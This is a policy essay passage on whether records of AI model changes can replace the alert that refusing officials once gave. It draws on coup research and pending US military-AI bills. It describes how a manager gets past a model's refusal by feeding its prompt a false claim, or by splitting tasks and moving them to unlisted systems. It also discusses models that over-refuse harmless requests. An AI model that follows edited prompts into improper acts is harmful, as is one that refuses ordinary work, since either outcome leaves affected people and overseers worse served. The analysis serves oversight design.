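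But in one famous American case, officials' refusals mattered even though they didn't stop the order from being carried out. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups lists it as an example of officials refusing instructions they thought unethical. On Saturday 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. Robert Bork, the next official in line, dismissed Cox that evening, after a delay of only a few hours. Three days later, after a public outcry, Nixon agreed to hand over the White House tapes that Cox had demanded. Within two weeks there was a new special prosecutor, and the House had begun looking into impeachment. The refusals were not the only cause, since Cox was already well known and had defended his demand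 on television the afternoon he was dismissed.

A refusal also informs the refuser's colleagues. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson summarises Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. A coup leader therefore has to convince each of them that the others have already agreed. One tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that they all support the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If a general objects, any others who oppose the coup learn that they are not alone.

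A notice sent only to an inspector general can't have that effect. The agency would have to show entries to the staff who use the system, so that a clerk who opened it on Wednesday would see that the system had declined the termination notices on Monday.

Replacing an AI system may also hide its refusals, even though people make the change and any of them could talk. Like the administrator, they may not know that the system refused anything. The next change of model may also not make the news as Anthropic's removal did. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May 2026 to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, so it doesn't need a public dispute to switch models.

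### How a record differs from a refusing official

An overseer who reads that version 41 of a model declined a task learns less than she would from an experienced clerk's refusal. People tend to take the clerk seriously because refusing puts her job at risk, while a model risks nothing and models decline many harmless requests.

The record can make up for some of this by including a reason that an auditor can check. Version 41 declined because the files showed no reviews, and she can open ten files to check that without forming an opinion about the model's judgement. This is another reason to link the entry to the refusal.

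Forethought's 2025 report also points out that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool, for instance with false information about recent events. Tuesday's edit may have worked this way. A clerk told that reviews now took place elsewhere could have telephoned the other office to check. The edited system did not question the claim, so the objection survived only in the refusal record.

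### Changes that leave no entry

The agency fills in its own register, so the person making the entries may be the one with the most to hide. If that person leaves something out, cryptography can't supply the missing entry.

The manager may not need to change the configuration. If the system checks for reviews only on large jobs, he could ask for the letters in 400 batches of ten. He could also have it write one polite template and add the names with ordinary mail-merge software. Neither method gives him anything to record, and neither does moving to an unlisted system.

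Loose wording in a statute can leave gaps as well. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would have Pentagon officials verify autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities before development and again before fielding. Each verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system. The bill narrows the gap by calling for tests to check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. But someone still has to decide which variants are similar enough, and a system with two sentences added to its prompt looks very similar to the original.

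The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts and safety filters, among other incidents. An alteration that the department ordered would be authorised, so on a plain reading the department would not have to report it.

The worst case for a change register is a system that never refused in the first place. According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the Pentagon sought an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The request came to light only because The Intercept sued for records. Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the phrase never made it into the signed contract. An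 agency may want fewer refusals just because many are silly. But if the benefits agency buys a model that will write any letter, there is no refusal on Monday and no edit on Tuesday, so the register is accurate but empty.

To catch this, an overseer has to test the first version as well as the changes. If the new system wrote 600 of the 680 letters that comparable systems mostly decline, it would stand out on its first day. Gillibrand's bill would help, because it would require the Pentagon to describe the key safeguards and summarise the tests when it told Congress about a new category of high-consequence AI. However, the bill would not require notice for later systems in the same category.

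### Whether anyone reads and understands the entry

Spending ten minutes on each of the estimated 29,000 change records a year at eleven agencies would take roughly 4,900 hours, or about three full-time staff, which is affordable. Staying alert is harder, because if thirty of those changes mattered, a reviewer would read about a thousand harmless ones for each one that did.

She could start with the edits that followed a refusal. Forethought's 2026 post also suggests having AI systems scrutinise such records and flag anything that looks suspicious. A model from another developer would be a sensible choice because it is less likely to share the blind spots of the system under review.

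Understanding an entry takes people who know the systems, and the Pentagon seems to be short of them. The division that helps teach the department's guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO also surveyed ten officials who were building ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, if some builders don't know whether anyone will monitor their system, a committee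 aide who has only one line about a prompt will need help understanding it.

How the entry is written can provide some of that help. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* says that whether the AI safeguards in the annual defence bill turn into box-checking depends in large part on whether agencies translate vague criteria into concrete specifications. An entry such as "Version 41 declined 20 times out of 20, version 42 never" is much harder to misread than "Effect on safety: minimal", which is enough to satisfy a form.

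Secrecy makes all of this worse because few people may read a classified entry. Forethought's 2026 post recommends giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and changing the law so that national security whistleblowers can talk to Congress. The two proposals support each other, because auditors could find the entry and somebody who works with the system could tell them what it means.

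### Whether the overseer acts

An overseer can fully understand an entry and still do nothing, because a committee chair may belong to the President's party or an inspector general may fear losing her job.

Clerks can be ignored too, but a clerk whose first listener does nothing can go to somebody else, while a register entry stays with the overseer the agency sent it to. That is another reason to send it to two overseers. The entry does last, however, so if this year's committee ignores it, the next majority or a claimant's lawyer can still read it.

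Notice can also make things worse by helping to justify the act. After the NSA's collection of phone records was leaked in 2013, a judge of the surveillance court reasoned that Congress had accepted the government's reading of the law by renewing it while that reading was available to members. A federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in 2015, partly because many members had not known about the programme. Until then, an incomplete and secret notice had helped to justify the programme it was supposed to check. The manager at the benefits agency could similarly argue that the inspector general had the entry for months and never objected.

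Congress could state in the statute that silence is not approval. It did something similar for military force in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which bars Presidents from inferring permission to fight from laws that don't expressly grant it. Such a clause would help in court, but the manager could still tell a reporter that silence meant approval.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Every number here is invented, so the results show only how the steps combine. Suppose that an improper order needs ten officials, and that each of them refuses openly with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alert is

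$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Now an AI system does the work of all ten, and the agency keeps a register. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the agency enters the change, a 0.9 chance that the entry is then true, and a 0.3 chance that an overseer who receives a true entry understands it. The chance of an alert is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \approx 0.22$$

If a link to the refusal record raises the last figure to 0.7, the result rises from 22% to about 50%. Perfect entry of changes without the link would raise it only to 27%.

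Real officials do not decide independently. They share a boss and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that on a share $c$ of orders all ten follow the same supervisor, so that either all refuse or none does, while each of them still refuses one order in ten overall. The chance of an alert becomes

$$0.65 - 0.55c$$

When $c$ is 0.5, the chance is about 38%. The linked register does better than the officials once $c$ passes roughly 0.27, and the plain register does better once $c$ passes 0.79. How well a register substitutes for officials therefore depends a good deal on how independent the officials were. Ten copies of one model with the same prompt are close to the extreme case, where $c$ is 1.

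The comparison also depends on how wrong the order is. If an order is so plainly wrong that each official refuses with probability 0.3, the chance of an alert from ten independent officials is 97%. But a manager who gives such an order has more reason to keep it out of the register. If the chance of an entry falls from 0.8 to 0.4, even the linked register gives only about a 25% chance of an alert. Officials are likely to become more reliable as orders get worse, while a register that depends on the manager becomes less reliable. This is probably the best argument for having software make the entries.

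An agency may also keep a few people in the process. Three independent officials produce an alert 27% of the time. Adding the linked register raises this to 64%, almost the rate for the ten officials, if the register and the officials fail independently. None of these figures includes the chance that somebody acts on the alert.

### Which of the six effects return

Unlike notice, a prior-approval rule can stop an act, if the approver is willing to refuse. Under Gillibrand's bill, an official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each high-consequence use of AI in writing before the Pentagon first deployed it. That might well stop a careless unit but, as with Schiff's bill, not a determined Secretary. The Coons and Reed bill would involve people outside the department in one case, exempting certain weapons that nobody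 continuously monitors if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days of hearing about them. After *Chadha*, a single committee's objection probably can't legally block the exemption.

Registering a replacement would restore the delay that a refusal causes only if the rules included a waiting period. Gillibrand's bill includes a short one, requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress at least 15 days before the first deployment. In "extraordinary circumstances", which the Secretary would determine, the Pentagon could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment instead.

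Of refusal's effects, the search for a substitute is the hardest to reproduce. Filling in a form is a nuisance, but it doesn't expose the manager to anyone new, as asking a second clerk would. He has to look for a willing person only if a rule requires someone else to agree.

If every step works, from recording the replacement to overseers understanding the entry, the register restores the alert that a refusal would have given. That alert reaches fewer people than an open resignation does, unless the agency publishes its entries or shows them to staff.

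In one respect, the record is better evidence than a person's testimony. If the agency keeps a running copy of version 41, an auditor can give it Monday's request two years later and see it decline again. The copy can't show what the manager said on the telephone, so the entry also has to name the people involved so that a committee can question them. Gillibrand's bill would require its notices to identify the accountable decision-makers and operators.

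A visible replacement may restore some of refusal's deterrent effect. Forethought's 2025 report suggests that many people who might seize power would try only if it were easy, so even safeguards they could remove with effort might prevent most attempts. If managers are like this, having to sign an entry next to Monday's refusal could make some of them reconsider. A leader who also controls the overseers has little to fear from such an entry. Nobody has measured either effect. A register could also deter the wrong person, such as an administrator who wants to fix a silly refusal.

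### The case for elected control

Voters choose the people who direct government agencies, and those people have to be able to make their tools work. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that built-in refusals are a crude way to control behaviour because they ignore context. It says that Anthropic, worried about biological weapons, programmed Claude to refuse the word "pathogen", which a disease researcher at the CDC has good reason to use. If that is right, whoever removed the restriction helped the public. The register entry for that change would look just like the administrator's, with one version that refused and a later one that complied.

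An entry gives an overseer grounds to ask whether the task was lawful and whether the stated reason is true, but it proves nothing by itself. If the user was a researcher reading about measles, answering both questions should take five minutes.

Another reason to let officials overrule an AI system is that fixed rules could prevent good changes. On AXRP, Davidson and his host, Daniel Filan, discuss governments automating their armies with systems that follow the letter of the law. The law is often unclear, and societies have sometimes changed for the better by breaking it. An automated army would already contain some answer to what it should do if California declared independence. Davidson had assumed that sensible rules would leave enough room for change, but he concedes that they might not. A rule that nobody may remove a refusal would have the same fault. A register is milder because officials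 can still remove the refusal, but somebody else must be able to see them do it.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI systems as extensions of the bureaucracy, with responsibility remaining with humans. A civil servant may defer to a system's output to justify a decision, much as she would to procedure or precedent. On this view, Tuesday's edit was more like rewriting the office manual than dismissing a clerk. A manual has no right to stay unchanged, but people who lost money under one edition should be able to find out what it said and who changed it, whether or not that edition was any good.

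Elected control also includes the legislature. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) calls for the armed forces to adopt tested AI faster and for Congress to set the limits for high-stakes uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, and it lists new notification requirements as one option. When a department removes a refusal in such an area, it may be settling a question that legislators have never considered. Notice lets them consider it, and they may still agree with the department.

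The main drawback is that officials may put up with bad refusals to avoid an awkward entry. Forethought's 2026 post accepts that rules on government AI may slow its adoption, and favors safeguards that interfere little with it. An agency could reduce the problem by treating complaints about refusals as routine. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, the Pentagon's October 2026 guidance has a similar procedure, which gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice that a model's outputs seem to violate the administration's principles of truthfulness and neutrality. If officials used it to complain about a refusal, the complaint and the answer would form a dated record of what each side wanted. As MeriTalk describes the procedure, though, that record would stay between the contractor and the department.

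### Refusal records, automatic flags and second signatures

Congress could protect the record of refusals without regulating changes to the systems. Forethought's 2026 post proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use that would legally count as federal records. Agencies may not destroy federal records without National Archives approval, and the public can request many of them. An overseer could then look for tasks that a system declined and the agency carried out anyway, including any that the manager moved to an unlisted system. She would still miss a change made before the system had refused anything.

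A system could instead send an automatic flag to somebody outside the agency. Forethought's 2026 post suggests committees or a body like the surveillance court, and Forethought's 2025 report recommends that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The big advantage is timing, since a flag about the 4,000 letters would go out on Monday, before anybody had thought of an edit. A flag also doesn't depend on a refusal, because a system can do the task and still report it.

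But whoever controls the prompt may be able to switch the flag off, and the false statement that fooled the system about reviews could also keep it from raising a flag. False alarms would also be a burden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is improper, and that the system flags 95% of improper requests and 1% of proper ones. Only about one flag in a hundred would then mark an improper request. Flags would have to cover only a short list of serious acts to be much use to a court.

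Requiring a second official to agree before any change to a safety setting takes effect would bring back a person who can refuse. Forethought's 2025 report recommends similar rules inside AI companies, such as having several people review all the code used to develop a model, and notes that two people might conspire. In an ordinary agency, indifference may be a bigger problem than collusion. If the manager writes the second signer's appraisal, the second signer will probably sign. The second signer needs to come from another office and to see Monday's refusal before deciding.

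Another AI system could serve a similar purpose. Davidson suggests on AXRP that one developer's model might control a military robot while another developer's model could shut it down. At the benefits agency, a second model could check every batch of letters for reviews before they went to the post room, with a different office in charge of its prompt. The manager would then need an edit from each office.

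| Arrangement | Does it catch an edit made before any refusal? | Does it catch a task moved elsewhere? | Does it work on a system that never refuses? | Does it delay the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change register | Yes, if the entry includes a wider test | No | Only if someone tests the first version | Only with a waiting period |
| Protected refusal record | No | Yes, if someone compares it with the agency's output | No | No |
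| Automatic flag | Only if the flag still works after the edit | Only if the first system flagged the request | Yes | Only if the overseer responds at once |
| Second signature on changes | Yes | No | No | Yes, until the signer agrees |

The refusal record complements the second signature by giving the signer something to judge. Together they add little work if the agency requires a signature only when an edit follows a refusal or weakens a safety setting. Urgent repairs would need an exception, perhaps one that lets the agency make the change at once and get the signature within two days. However, the manager could use that exception by calling his letters urgent, and they would be sent before anyone could object.
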